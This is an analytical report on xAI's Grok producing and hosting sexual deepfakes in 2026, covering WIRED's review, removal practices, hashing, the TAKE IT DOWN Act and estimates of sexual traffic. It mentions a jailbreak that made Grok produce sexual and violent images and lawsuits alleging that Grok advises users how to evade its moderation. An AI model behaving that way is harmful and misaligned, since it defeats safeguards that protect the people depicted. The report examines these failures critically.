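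Even if the images were made before xAI's January pledge, the company left forbidden pictures on its own website for nearly five months after saying it had stopped Grok from making them. If they were made later, its filters failed. WIRED's report establishes different things about making, hosting and sharing the images.

| Activity | What the June review establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
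| Making | Users made the items with Grok Imagine at some point since July 2025 | Whether they did so after the January restrictions, and how often such requests succeeded |
| Hosting | Grok.com still showed the items to anyone with the link in June 2026 | How many similar items it held, and for how long |
| Sharing | Users posted some of the links on X within days of the report | How many people opened them |

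The evidence that Grok.com hosted the deepfakes is the strongest, because reporters only had to open the page to see them. Clubic says dozens of sexual deepfakes were still accessible that week. Recent posts on X also show that people were still sharing the links, however old the images were.

### Why the review gives no rate

As in January, WIRED saw only links that users had shared and reporters had come across, so dividing the dozens of sexualised items by the hundreds of links would not give the share of Grok's output that is sexual.

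The share of sexual material among the links depends partly on where reporters found them. A search engine, where heise online says some Grok pages turned up in January, returns pages that match the query, and members of a deepfake forum post links that interest them. If reporters take most of their links from such places, a high share of sexual material mainly reflects where they looked. The same problem affects a comparison with WIRED's January review of about 1,200 links. Even if the share of explicit items had halved by June, a change in where the reporters found links could account for it.

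The 4chan study, by contrast, collected posts systematically. It followed one community for 41 days and gathered 3,661 threads, with 80,366 posts that contained images or videos. The researchers used one classifier to pick out the sexually explicit images, another to find those that were entirely AI-generated, and a third to find photos in which AI had altered only parts of the body. Because they fixed the dates and the rule for inclusion in advance, they can calculate what share of that forum's images fell into each group, but they can't apply those figures to other forums.

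Nobody outside xAI can do the same for Grok.com. IBTimes UK says the findings "likely offer only a glimpse" of what users create. The report gives no basis for estimating how many private images there are or whether they are similar.

### How other chatbots handled the prompts

WIRED also tried the prompts in four other chatbots. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them as inappropriate. Google's Gemini rejected one request but generated an image of a celebrity in a giant's hand. Google declined to comment.

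The comparison is biased against Grok. The prompts seem to have come from images that users had already made with Grok, in which case it had complied with each prompt at least once. A set of prompts that had worked on Gemini would probably include some that Grok refuses. To compare the systems fairly, a tester would have to write prompts without knowing which systems accept them, then give them to all five on the same day.

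We also learn less from Claude's refusal than from the others. Claude recognised the request as improper, but it could not have produced the picture because it doesn't generate or edit images, as SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) points out when discussing a later test. That leaves two image generators that refused and one that let a request through.

IBTimes UK doesn't say how many prompts WIRED used or how often it repeated them. A filter that failed one time in ten would still have about an 81% chance of blocking two prompts out of two. The refusals by ChatGPT and Meta AI therefore show only that they did better than Grok on these requests, not that their safeguards are reliable. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the AI security company Mindgard had previously got ChatGPT to produce graphic images that were more realistic than Grok's.

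ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused Reuters' requests in January, which makes the comparison more convincing. Gemini may have lapsed in June because of the type of request. Reuters had told the chatbots that the people in the photos did not consent, whereas a request for a fantasy scene contains no such warning and may contain no obviously sexual words.

Henry Ajder, who has tracked explicit synthetic media for almost a decade, told WIRED that xAI and X might have changed their model after January but had not brought it up to the standard of other mainstream tools. The two sets of tests support this comparison, but they do not show that xAI could have met that standard while keeping Spicy mode, since OpenAI, for one, bans erotic images altogether.

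### Fewer images of undressed people

Researchers told WIRED that filters introduced since January appeared to have reduced the nudification of real people, and that such images had become noticeably less common on X. IBTimes UK doesn't name these researchers or give any counts from them, but their impression agrees with the fall that AI Forensics measured on X by mid-January.

Meanwhile, users of Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the stricter moderation. Their complaints are useful evidence, since people who want such images have no reason to exaggerate the strength of xAI's filters. But they don't show whether the users gave up or found another way to ask. The March cut in free access to Grok Imagine may also account for part of the decline.

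Nudification could well have fallen while sexual videos of celebrities persisted. The measures xAI described to the Canadian commissioner included better detection of requests to remove or change clothing in a photo. That detection would not stop a user who describes an entire scene with a famous actress, because the request doesn't ask for a change of clothes and may not include a photo.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the published accounts don't distinguish between items that users made from text alone and items that began with an uploaded picture. If it is right, the changes since January protected private people more than famous ones, because abusers can generally depict a private person only by editing a photo.

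### Silence, then removal

Neither xAI nor X answered WIRED's questions about the material. IBTimes UK reports that the images and videos disappeared from Grok.com shortly afterwards, and that X took down the corresponding links for breaking its rules. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) says that only part of the material became unavailable.

The removals were the closest the companies came to a reply. X had said in April that it banned explicit deepfakes made without consent, and by citing its rules in June it effectively accepted that the posts broke them. The Grok.com removals came with no such explanation. The timing suggests that WIRED's inquiry prompted the removals, though neither company confirmed this.

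If so, the companies' checks had missed the items. xAI had told the Canadian commissioner, who published findings on the same day as WIRED, that it carried out "further proactive checks" across social networks to find and flag such content. Those checks may have caught a great deal, since a search of what is still online doesn't include what the companies have already removed. But some of the links were on X, which belongs to the same group as xAI and should have been the easiest place for it to check.

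It is not known whether the companies then searched for similar images or removed only the ones WIRED had asked about. A dead link also does not prove that a company has deleted the file. The lawsuits that Oregon and Virginia filed in November allege that many of the sexualised images of children identified on X in January remained accessible at separate addresses after their removal, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

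Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, a report for the Associated Press, quotes a statement the company made when the two states sued, which said that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. The company said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image and video tool, and that it takes action against the accounts of people who try to break its safeguards. The statement as Rankin reports it doesn't mention the images from June. It is hard to call the company's response to those images prompt, since users could still open them until a journalist asked about them. The company has also not said whether it suspended the people who made them.

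### Errors in later accounts

Most of the errors in the coverage come from confusing hosting deepfakes with generating them. Social Media Today wrote that Grok was still enabling users to generate deepfake nudes of "pretty much anyone", although WIRED had reviewed existing links and the victims it identified were famous. *xAI обещала остановить дипфейки со знаменитостями в Grok Imagine* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, has a subheading about journalists finding dozens of new violations in just a couple of days, but the recent activity was the sharing of some links. InternetUA wrote that Grok was continuing to generate dozens of sexualised deepfakes. It also called the Canadian commissioner's findings preliminary, when they were final. WIRED was more careful and used the words "still hosting" in its article's address.

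IBTimes UK made a different mistake when it wrote that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) had estimated three million "explicit" images in January. CCDH's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) calls them only "sexualized". Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, said of the June material that explicit content was "still being hosted on Grok and shared on X".

At least one automated summary attributes a count of 15,000 images in two hours to the June report. That figure doesn't fit a review of a few hundred links, and outsiders have no way to count Grok.com's output. It works out at 7,500 images an hour, close to the total of about 7,900 an hour, sexual or not, that Genevieve Oh's count implies for X in early January. The number therefore probably comes from the surge of images on X around the turn of the year and may include harmless pictures, so it doesn't belong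 in an account of what WIRED found in June.

### Later tests in 2026

WIRED doesn't appear to have repeated its review by early December. It returned to the subject in November, but *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites that article for the claims in the state lawsuits, not for a new search of Grok.com. The Record reports that the lawsuits allege Grok can still make non-consensual sexual images and even advises users on how to get round its moderation. These allegations are not a substitute for reviewing a second set of links.

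In July, Axios reported that Mindgard had found a jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get past a system's safeguards, that made Grok produce sexual and violent images. Mindgard shared a video of the jailbreak still working, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios's journalists tried the prompt. Mindgard said that persistence could eventually succeed. Both results are possible with a filter that usually works, but they don't show how many attempts an ordinary user would need. The company behind Grok didn't respond to Axios.

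The Guardian tried a much simpler request in an experiment published on 1 October. According to SmarterArticles, a reporter gave four chatbots an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. Grok removed the hijab when asked, but both Grok and ChatGPT declined to remove a woman's dress. Grok's refusal is only one result, but it is consistent with what WIRED's researchers had said about plain requests to undress people.

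Grok then offered a "less explicit version" of the edit, in which the dress might be replaced with underwear. In March, xAI's lawyers had said that Grok no longer made this kind of picture of real women. The woman in the test was invented, so the offer did not necessarily break xAI's rules, but SmarterArticles doesn't suggest that Grok could tell she wasn't real.

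## How shared images stay online and how they are removed

Even if xAI deletes a picture from Grok.com, copies that other people have already made remain. Different companies or people may control these copies, and each one has to be removed separately.

### Where one picture ends up

If a user of standalone Grok makes a sexual image from a classmate's photo and creates a link to share it, xAI's servers hold the file. The link is hard to guess, but others can find it once someone posts it publicly. WIRED's January report, *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X*, describes links that reporters found through Google or on a deepfake pornography forum.

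The user can also share the picture on X by posting the Grok.com link, which leads to the file xAI hosts, or by uploading the image, which creates a separate copy on X. Deleting one copy does not delete the other. Anyone who sees the picture can also save it and upload it to another site.

| Where the picture is | Who can remove it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| File on Grok.com | xAI | Uploads to X, saved copies |
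| Post on X with a Grok.com link | X or the person who posted it | The file on Grok.com |
| Post on X with an uploaded image | X or the person who posted it | X's own file at its direct address, the original on Grok.com |
| Search result | The search engine | The page it led to |
| Copy on another site | That site's operator | All the others |

An image on X can stay online after its post is deleted because social networks commonly store posts and images separately. The post contains the image's address, and deleting the post does not necessarily delete the file there. In January the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) found that Grok's images were still accessible at their direct addresses after the posts were gone, according to Engadget. A company may have good reason to keep a file as evidence for the police, but it can do so without keeping it public.

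Search engines make surviving copies easy to find. Ding and colleagues describe an audit in which Genevieve Oh, who also counted Grok's images in January, ran 6,000 Google searches about 100 public figures. When she searched for a name with "deepfake", a deepfake pornography site appeared on the first page 99.69% of the time. Someone who types "deepfake" is already looking for such material, so the result doesn't show what an employer would find by searching for the name alone.

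Copies on other sites are the hardest to remove. The 4chan study, *From Celebrities to Anyone*, identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes on a single message board in 41 days, and found that the board's users relied on a network of outside sites to exchange pictures and tools. It concludes that moderation on any one platform is not enough. Occasionally, a company that provides services to a site can take a great deal offline at once. Mr. Deepfakes, the forum whose size Conger and colleagues compared with Grok's output, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off, but the closure could not delete what its users had already downloaded.

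### Reports, sweeps and fingerprints

Many removals begin with a report, so somebody must first see the picture and recognise the problem. If a picture is hosted on Grok.com and people share the link in a forum, the woman it shows may never learn that it exists.

Companies can also search for forbidden content themselves. X Corp. and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they began "sweeps" for it on 28 December and ran more in early January, examining prompts as well as images. Access to prompts gives xAI an advantage over other sites the pictures reach, which can scan only the images. Sweeps can also lead to the people responsible. Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), in some cases after X reported them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

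A third method is to match pictures against digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known images. The strictest kind of hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so resizing a picture defeats it. Image matching therefore often uses perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the picture changes slightly.

A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares, then writes 1 for every square brighter than the average and 0 for every other square, giving 64 digits. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their digits differ and declares a match if the count is at or below a threshold, say 10. A resized copy would normally pass this test. If the digits of unrelated pictures were like coin tosses, two such pictures would match by accident about once in 100 million comparisons, so checking one upload against a million known images would produce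 a false match about 1% of the time. Practical systems use longer hashes for this reason.

Changing the matching threshold doesn't help detect a newly generated picture, because its hash isn't on any list yet. Even reusing the same photo and prompt can produce a different pose or background. An edit that changes only the clothes might have a hash close to that of the original holiday photo, but that photo isn't on any list of abuse images, and adding it would block a harmless picture.

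Hashes are more useful after the first removal, when they can stop people uploading the same file again. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, suggests in its guidance for businesses that platforms use hashes this way and share them with other companies. It recommends the national center's Take It Down service, which is separate from the law of the same name, for images of minors, and StopNCII.org for images of adults. The only hash lists xAI mentioned to the Canadian commissioner were for CSAM.

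### How much stayed online

The best figure on how long images stay online comes from CCDH's sample of 20,000 images, which contained 101 sexualised images of children. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 were still in public posts on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. One was a schoolgirl's selfie that a user had asked Grok to change so that she wore a bikini. The sample ended on 8 January, so all 29 had been up for at least a week. The same rate across all 4.6 million images would give about 6,700 such images, although with so few cases the true number could be anywhere from about 4,500 to 9,600.

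The lawsuits that Oregon and Virginia filed in November give nearly the same percentage, but measured from a different starting point. According to The Record's summary, almost 30% of the images were still available a week or more after they "were flagged". Neither Engadget nor Holyrood mentions CCDH or anyone else reporting the images to X by then, so the week more likely runs from the day Grok posted them. Leaving them up after a report would be a worse failure than not finding them. But even if nobody had reported them, X missed them while it was sweeping for this kind of material.

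X may not have removed all of the other 72 images, since some users may have deleted their own posts or closed their accounts. An image could also still be viewed at its direct address after its post had disappeared, so 71% is the share of images that were no longer in public posts, not the share that X had deleted.

X Corp. told the Canadian commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts that it identified as CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) after reports from users in Canada. Without the number of reports, nobody can calculate how often X acted on them. The count also depends on X's own judgement of what qualified, and may leave out many pictures of women in bikinis. xAI could not supply a similar count for standalone Grok.

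*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) is the clearest test of how X responds to reports, though it predates the Grok crisis. Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of those reported as non-consensual nudity in more than three weeks.

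The difference is too large to be due to chance. The most likely explanation is that platforms risk liability for infringement in the United States if they ignore a valid copyright notice, whereas no federal law at the time put similar pressure on them over intimate images. Copyright is a poor substitute for such a law because the rights in a photo usually belong to the person who took it, who may not be the person in it. The audit covered only X at one point in time, and X may handle reports differently now that it has a legal duty to act on them.

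### What the Take It Down Act requires

That duty comes from section 3 of the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Its criminal ban on publishing intimate images without consent took effect immediately, in May 2025, while platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal.

Only the person shown, or someone authorised to act for them, can make a removal request under the Act. According to the FTC's guidance, they don't need an account on the platform. The request must be in writing and include a signature, contact details, enough information to locate the image, and a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. Journalists and researchers therefore can't start the process without that authorisation. WIRED's inquiry in June, after which the Grok.com files became unavailable, was not a request under the Act unless one of the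 women had authorised it.

The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after it receives a valid request. If a user posts a picture on Monday and the victim finds it on Thursday and sends a valid request at noon that day, the platform has until noon on Saturday to remove it. By then the picture may have been public for five days.

Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies", so the victim doesn't have to report each duplicate. A second picture that Grok made from the same photo needs its own request because it isn't identical to the first. It is debatable whether a cropped copy counts as identical. The Act doesn't require platforms to block later uploads of the same image, although the FTC advises them to consider it.

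The duty covers "intimate visual depictions", which roughly means pictures that show uncovered genitals or female nipples, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. Most of the pictures that @Grok posted in January showed people in bikinis or underwear and would fall outside that definition. Some are borderline. Engadget describes one of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini with white fluid on her head.

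The removal duty probably applies to deepfakes, but this is not certain. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis for members of Congress, points out that the criminal part of the law treats "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, whereas the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". A court could conclude that Congress left forgeries out of the removal duty. The better reading is that Congress included them, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The FTC takes this view and tells consumers that the law applies to deepfakes made with AI.

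Critics of the law worry instead that platforms will remove too much. Platforms are not liable for removing a lawful picture in good faith, but they risk a penalty if they leave up an unlawful one. The Act also gives the person who posted the picture no right to contest its removal. This imbalance does little harm when the picture is a sexual deepfake of a private person, but it could matter more for a satirical image of a politician, or for an adult performer whose rival files false removal requests.

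### Whether the duty reaches Grok.com

X is plainly the kind of service the law is meant to cover. Whether it also covers Grok.com depends on the definition of a "covered platform". A website that serves the public qualifies if it "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content", or if it publishes, hosts or makes available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of its business.

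Grok.com is mainly for asking a chatbot questions, which makes it less likely to meet the first test. But the law firm ZwillGen notes that the Act doesn't define "primarily" or explain what makes something a forum. A court might look at the whole website, or it might treat Grok Imagine and its public pages as a separate service. xAI also told the Canadian commissioner that the user who enters a prompt is responsible for generating the image, which makes it harder for the company to argue in the United States that the images are not user-generated content.

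On the second test, xAI could reply that its rules forbid such images and that it removes those it finds. The FTC has nonetheless applied the law to tools that make images. In May its staff wrote to operators of nudification sites, saying it had "reason to believe" the sites were covered platforms (FTC, 2026). The letter quotes both tests without choosing between them. Those sites exist only to nudify images, so they fit the second test far more easily than a general chatbot does. Still, the letter suggests that the agency won't exempt a website merely because AI makes its pictures.

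The image must also have been "published" on the platform, another word the Act doesn't define. An image whose link is circulating on X probably qualifies, since anyone can open it, while one that the user never shares probably doesn't. It is less clear whether a link sent to one friend counts. The Congressional Research Service cites a dictionary definition that would exclude private messages, but also a federal court that treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing.

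A victim who finds a Grok.com link on X would therefore do best to send a request to both companies. X can remove the post, but the Act does not clearly require it to have the file deleted from xAI's servers, even though the two companies have the same owner. If the post contains a link but no picture, X might argue that the image was never on its platform, although it removed such links in June under its own rules.

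### Enforcement up to December 2026

A platform that fails to comply faces civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC enforces the removal duty, and victims can complain to it but can't sue the platform under this part of the Act. Early in the year, a group of 35 attorneys general urged the company to honour removal requests before the law required it and to eliminate the images Grok had already produced, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

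In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sent reminders to 15 companies. They included X but not xAI, according to the FTC's (2026) announcement on 19 May that its complaints website had opened. On 20 May the agency sent warnings to 12 companies that offered nudification tools, asking each to make contact within 48 hours about its plan to comply. Such warnings are not formal findings that a company broke the law.

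On 19 May, the lawmakers who had led the TAKE IT DOWN Act asked the FTC how many resources it would devote to investigations, according to the Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar's *Salazar, Klobuchar, Cruz, Dean Request Information on Implementation of TAKE IT DOWN* (2026). In September the FTC was still encouraging the public to send it cases, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) has advice for people whose requests have gone unanswered for 48 hours. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or penalty under the removal provisions, against X or anyone else.

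The Justice Department has acted more forcefully, though against easier targets. In June it seized websites that published fake nude images of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). Seizing a domain blocks access to every page at that address, and victims don't each have to request it. This is practical for a site devoted to such images, but hardly for X or Grok.com, which millions of people use for other things.

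## The estimate that sexual use makes up most of Grok's traffic

In late June 2026, about two weeks after WIRED's report on Grok.com, The Information published an article by Grace Kay and Theo Wayt about xAI's expansion of its image and video tools. Gruber quotes the article's estimate, from two recent xAI employees, that pornographic images and videos, adult role-play chats and "other NSFW activity" drove "well over half of Grok's overall traffic". NSFW ("not safe for work") usually refers to sexual material, but people also use it for gore.

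### The date and the coverage

The Information must have published the article by Wednesday 24 June, because it linked to it on the page for that day's edition of its daily video programme, in which Wayt discussed the article under the title "xAI Bets on Grok's Racy Side". *Chatbot de Elon Musk impulsionado por pornografia?* (Laranjeira, 2026) covered a report on Grok and pornography for a Portuguese business site the same afternoon. Lee, writing on Friday 26 June, dates the article to Thursday, possibly because Engadget picked up the story that day.

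The estimate doesn't establish that image generation is the most-used part of Grok, though the headline of Engadget's article, *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think* (Bell, 2026), could give that impression. The estimate combines images and videos with text chats, without a breakdown. Bell also mentions "huge volumes of requests for erotica", many of which may have been for stories.

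The evidence about images is less direct. According to the passage Gruber quotes, many of the most popular posts on forums for Grok users are pornographic, and SpaceX promoted the popularity of its video tools before its stock-market listing. Popular forum posts show what keen users like to look at, which may differ from what most people ask Grok to do.

According to Bell, an internal analysis found that a "significant proportion of requests" to xAI's coding model were also for "porn or nude images". Users had apparently noticed that this model cost less than the others. A coding model normally returns text, so some of these requests may have produced written pornography or failed.

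This finding is narrower than the headline estimate but probably more reliable, because someone at xAI seems to have examined actual requests. It also shows that the company could sort requests by subject when it wanted to. But "significant" could mean a tenth or a half, and people who seek out a cheap model for pornography may not resemble Grok's other users.

### What "traffic" could mean

Neither Gruber's excerpt nor Bell's article defines "traffic". The word could mean visits, users, requests, computing time or the amount of data sent, and the share of sexual use could be very different for each.

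Suppose that 1,000 people each open a chatbot once in a day. 150 of them want only sexual material and send 40 requests each, or 6,000 in total. The other 850 send five requests each, or 4,250 in total. Suppose also that 600 of the sexual requests are for videos, and that a video takes as much computing as 50 ordinary requests.

| Measure | Sexual use | All use | Sexual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 150 | 1,000 | 15% |
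| Visits | 150 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Requests | 6,000 | 10,250 | 59% |
| Computing, in units of one ordinary request | 35,400 | 39,650 | 89% |

All four percentages describe the same day. If a fraction f of users send only sexual requests, and each sends k times as many as the average for everyone else, the sexual share of requests is

fk/(fk + 1 − f).

When f is 15%, the share passes one half once k exceeds about 5.7. Role-play could easily produce that ratio, because every line a user types in a long conversation is a new request, while someone checking a football score may send only one. The share would probably also be high if traffic were measured by data, since video files are large. Long coding jobs by other users would lower the share of computing time.

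"Traffic" most likely means requests, partly because the internal analysis of the coding model counted requests. If so, the estimate could be true even if a large majority of Grok's users never ask for anything sexual. "Driven by" is also ambiguous, since it could also cover non-sexual requests from people who came for sexual use, such as a question about the weather after an erotic chat.

### The period, the products and the employees' knowledge

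The description of the employees as "recent" suggests they left not long before June, but it doesn't show when they last saw usage figures. Requests to undress people surged at the new year, and in March xAI restricted free use of Grok Imagine, so an estimate for the first week of January would cover a different mix of users from an estimate for May.

It is also unclear which products the two employees meant. "Overall traffic" could cover the @Grok account, the private chatbot inside X and standalone Grok. It could also include traffic from outside developers who pay to use xAI's models in their own apps, in which case a single popular role-play app might account for many requests. xAI's rules for its own website might not have affected that app's users.

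The employees may have seen a company dashboard, examined a sample of requests or formed an impression from their own work. An impression could be badly skewed, because somebody assigned to Ani, the flirtatious avatar, would see far more sexual use than somebody who worked on search. Two colleagues might also have seen the same chart, in which case their estimates wouldn't be independent.

Bell reports that some employees disliked working on Ani and that others were "embarrassed and disturbed" by the sexualised images of real people. Former staff who felt this way might overestimate the problem, though nothing indicates whether the two sources shared these feelings. But people who worked at xAI could have had access to information that no outsider has. "Well over half" also leaves a margin for error. If the estimate were 65%, it could be ten points too high and sexual use would still be the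 majority.

The estimate is plausible because people who wanted sexual material had good reason to choose Grok. xAI had embraced such material to attract users, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, whereas OpenAI blocked erotic images.

### Evidence from the public account

*Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, is the best independent study of what people ask Grok. Its findings are very different from the estimate, but they cover only the @Grok account. The peer-reviewed study collected 41,735 exchanges between 15 August and 17 November 2025. The researchers sampled 500 conversations a day, spread across the hours in proportion to each hour's activity the week before.

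They then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the exchanges by purpose. Information seeking accounted for 51%, fact-checking for 21.7%, requests for opinions and advice for 12.8%, and creative or generative requests for 12.4%. If sexual requests mostly belonged to this last group, they made up at most about an eighth of the exchanges, and probably much less, because the group also includes harmless creative requests.

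On 100 exchanges that two of the researchers had coded, Gemini's agreement with them reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 after they refined its instructions. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Gemini sometimes mistook arguments with Grok for information seeking or fact-checking, but such errors are unlikely to have hidden a majority of sexual requests. It matters more that the sample contains only requests Grok answered, which were about 62% of requests.

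Mei and colleagues' findings contradict the employees' estimate only if @Grok accounts for a large part of Grok's traffic. If w is @Grok's share of all requests, b is the sexual share of requests everywhere else, and 12.4% of requests to @Grok are sexual (a deliberately high assumption), the overall sexual share is 0.124w + b(1 − w). For an overall share of 60%, b would have to be 72% if @Grok received a fifth of all requests, and 92% if it received two-fifths. If @Grok received more than about 46% of requests, the overall share could not reach 60% even if every other request were sexual.

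The value of w is unknown, but people used @Grok heavily. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts that called on it in the last seven days of August 2025, or about a million a day. If the employees are right, the private services must have been either much busier than @Grok or used overwhelmingly for sexual content. Both are plausible, since few people want to request pornography in a public thread under their own account name.

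The mix of requests to @Grok also changed quickly. The account posted about 490,000 images a day during the nine days from 31 December, according to Conger and colleagues' total. That is nearly half the number of requests of all kinds it received each day in late August.

Genevieve Oh's figure of 85% for early January is a share of @Grok's images on one day, so it doesn't confirm the estimate of "well over half". It leaves out questions that Grok answered in words, and it includes merely suggestive pictures, which the employees might not have called pornographic. If most people used a service to ask questions, sexual content could make up 85% of its images but only 10% of its requests.

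The conversations that AI Forensics analysed in January were largely sexual, and they are closer to the private use being estimated here. But they were not a random sample, so they are some evidence that sexual use was common but don't help much in estimating its share of Grok's traffic.

### Output and web visits

SpaceX's share prospectus gives an idea of how much image and video generation happened out of public view. Lee reports that, according to the filing, xAI's models generated 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in the first quarter of 2026, or about 330 million images a day. If that average is a fair guide to the week in January when @Grok's posting peaked, @Grok posted only about one image that week for every 700 the models made.

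The January counts therefore covered a tiny part of Grok's image output. Their percentages can't be applied to the rest, because @Grok's images were public and mostly edits of other people's photos, while private users could ask for anything from a company logo to a pornographic video. The 10 billion images may also have come from fewer than 10 billion requests, since a generator can return several pictures for one prompt.

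Lee criticises the filing for leaving out "the fact that a substantial portion of that output was adult content". The evidence doesn't establish this, because the employees estimated a share of traffic that included text chats, and the sexual share of images alone could be larger or smaller. That share is probably not small, but nobody has published a figure.

Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, found that web visits to Grok fell by 22% from January to May 2026. The tighter filters and the March restriction on Grok Imagine may have driven away people who wanted sexual images. Visits could also have dropped because the news coverage faded or because users moved to the app, where their use would not count as web visits.

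If total traffic falls while the volume of sexual use stays the same, the sexual share rises. Suppose that 45 of every 100 visits in January were for sexual purposes. If all 22 lost visits were for other purposes, the sexual share in May would be 45 out of 78, or 58%. If all 22 were for sexual purposes, the share would be 23 out of 78, or 29%. Similarweb's figure is equally consistent with both cases, so it isn't evidence for or against the employees' estimate.

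### No figure for images of real people

The estimate includes erotic fiction, role-play with imaginary characters, and pictures and videos of invented adults. None of these needs to involve a real person, so the estimate is not a measure of non-consensual imagery. A user who spends every evening in an erotic conversation with Ani adds hundreds of requests to the total without making a deepfake.

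The employees' estimate is compatible with either a small or a large share of non-consensual imagery, because it does not include the fraction of sexual requests that produced images of real people who had not agreed to them. If sexual requests made up 60% of traffic and that fraction were 1%, non-consensual images would account for 0.6% of all requests. If the fraction were 30%, they would account for 18%.

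Even if only a very small fraction of Grok's sexual images showed real people without their consent, there could be a great many victims. If half of the 10 billion monthly images were sexual, and one in 1,000 of those showed a real person without consent, Grok would make 5 million such images a month. Both assumptions are invented, but the result exceeds CCDH's estimate that @Grok posted 3 million sexualised images in total during the January surge.

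This mixture creates the engineering problem that Bell describes. xAI's staff had to let Grok hold sexual chats while blocking prompts that might lead to child sexual abuse material, and they found no "quick fixes".

### Revenue and xAI's response

Bell infers from the estimate that a "decent amount" of xAI's revenue comes from pornography and other adult content. That may be true, but traffic is a poor guide to revenue. Free users send requests without paying, and a subscriber who makes 1,000 pictures may pay the same as one who makes ten. The March restriction probably strengthened the link between traffic and revenue, because it required a subscription for more than limited use of the image tools. The coding model may also bring in revenue, though its users apparently chose it because it was cheap.

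Neither Bell nor Lee reports a reply from xAI to the estimate. The company could check the estimate by classifying a random sample of requests from each service over a stated month. Mei and colleagues note that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic already study how people use their chatbots by analysing anonymous logs. Measuring the share of sexual requests should be much easier than counting non-consensual deepfakes, since it doesn't require knowing whether the person pictured is real or has consented.

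## Why xAI permitted sexual content

The sexual traffic that two former employees described in June 2026 followed from choices xAI had made a year earlier. In spring 2025, the company asked its human data team, which trains Grok how to respond, to sign a waiver agreeing to work with "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". The Washington Post obtained a copy and published an investigation in early February 2026. The newspaper drew on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and with people familiar with Musk's thinking. Musk and xAI did not respond to its request for comment.

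### Documents and unnamed sources

The Post says it obtained documents for only two of its main findings, the waiver and the instructions for Grok's companions. The rest come from unnamed sources, and one of them comes from a single source.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Staff had to accept work with sexual material | A copy of the waiver; two former employees |
| xAI made its companion Ani sexual and possessive by design | Source code from Grok.com, which the Post verified |
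| Musk championed "user active seconds" as a metric | Two unnamed people |
| xAI first advised staff to skip sexual material, then dropped that rule by summer 2025 | Three unnamed people for the old rule, two for the change |
| Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone | One unnamed person's estimate |
| X's safety teams repeatedly warned management | Two unnamed people |
| xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025 | Two unnamed people |

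A company with strict rules might ask for the same waiver, because somebody has to view sexual material to train a filter that blocks it. The change in the labelling rules is stronger evidence. According to the Post's sources, xAI had told staff to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it. The company therefore knew that labelling such material could teach Grok to produce it, but by the summer it allowed the labelling. One person who worked on the image generator said that labelling AI-generated nudes had become acceptable. Another employee said the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations.

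The 90% estimate comes from the same person who worked on the image generator, and it may be too high if refused requests seldom reached the people who labelled images. The date matters more than the percentage. From spring 2025 onwards, this person often came across requests to undress people, so at least some xAI staff were seeing them more than six months before the January crisis.

The source code is the clearest evidence. xAI's instructions for Ani, the flirtatious avatar, describe a character who is "always a little horny" and "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", and who expects the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another companion was supposed to leave users "breathless and wanting more right now". The code proves that xAI decided to offer sexual and romantic chat, but because these characters are invented, it doesn't show whether anyone decided to let users undress real people.

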